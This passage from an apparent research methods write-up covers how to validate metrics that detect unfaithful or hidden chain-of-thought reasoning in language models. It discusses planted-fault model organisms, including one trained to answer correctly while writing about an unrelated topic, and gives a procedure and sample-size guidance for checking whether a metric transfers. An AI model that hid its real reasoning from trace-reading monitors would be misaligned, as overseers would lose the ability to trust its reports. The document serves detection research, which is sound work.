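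This trend undermines controls. Suppose removing the trace lowers the probability of a control's answer from 0.90 to 0.10, while a model that ignores its trace stays at 0.90. A researcher could separate the two by flagging any model whose probability falls by less than 0.40. A newer control might fall only from 0.95 to 0.85 on the same task, and it would be flagged even if it still uses its trace whenever it has one. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 20% without a trace, and researchers have to recheck such a choice for every new model. METR's division of clues into those that do and don't require a trace will also change with new models.

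An expired task may still be useful for planting other faults. A newer model that can do the task silently should be easier to train as an internalized organism, which has to answer correctly while writing about an unrelated topic. That organism would be a better test of whether a metric can detect hidden reasoning, but a metric that removes the trace would need a harder task for its control.

Tasks with adjustable difficulty are the easiest to renew, because an experimenter can enlarge the grid in the island task or add operations to an arithmetic chain until accuracy without a trace falls again. This also lengthens the traces, so the experimenter should measure false alarms again at the new difficulty.

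### Checking transfer before relying on a metric

The following procedure assumes the metric has already passed a test on planted faults. The experimenter should settle the metric's direction, threshold and implementation before starting.

1. Measure the current model's accuracy without a trace on the planted-fault tasks. If the control no longer needs its trace, replace the tasks or make them harder, and repeat the original test.

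2. Collect traces from the intended use and have experts label them without seeing the metric's scores. Record how often the experts agree before they discuss the cases. If they use an existing dataset, check what its codes mean against the data itself.

3. Score the metric separately on right and wrong answers, and compare it with trace length and with a classifier that sees only the question. If its advantage disappears within both groups, it was probably predicting correctness.

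4. Add a test that doesn't depend on experts reading the traces, such as reversed questions or unmentioned hints whose effect has been confirmed by repeated sampling. A metric that agrees with the experts but fails here may be responding only to visible signs.

5. Vary the subject, the model and the length of the task one at a time. Include sound traces at every length, because the false-alarm rate may change even if sensitivity doesn't.

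6. Run several metrics through the same tests, and check whether those that did best on planted faults also do best on the unplanted ones. If the order reverses, the planted faults are a poor guide to choosing a metric for this use.

The sample has to be large enough that a metric's failure is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's right answers provide 26 unfaithful and 137 faithful traces. With a sample of that size, an AUROC of 0.65 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.12 if the traces are independent. With 100 of each, the margin is about ±0.08. Both margins are wider if the traces are related.

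The experimenter should also decide in advance how good a result the intended use requires. An AUROC of 0.65 might help choose which traces a human reviews first, but it wouldn't justify letting a system act because its trace had passed. If the metric works on algebra but fails on biomedical questions, the experimenter can still use it for algebra, checking it again when the model changes.
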